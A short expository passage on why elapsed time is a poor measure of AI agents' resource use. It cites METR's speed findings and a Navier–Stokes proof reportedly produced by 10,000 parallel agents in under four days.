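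**Elapsed time** matters most when someone is waiting for the result, or when each step of a project depends on the one before. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but doesn't publish exact times because they vary widely with the provider and the setup. Elapsed time is a poor measure of the resources used, since an operator can often shorten it by running more agents in parallel. The Navier–Stokes proof took 10,000 agents less than four days. A single agent would need a century to work as many hours, and might never have found the proof.
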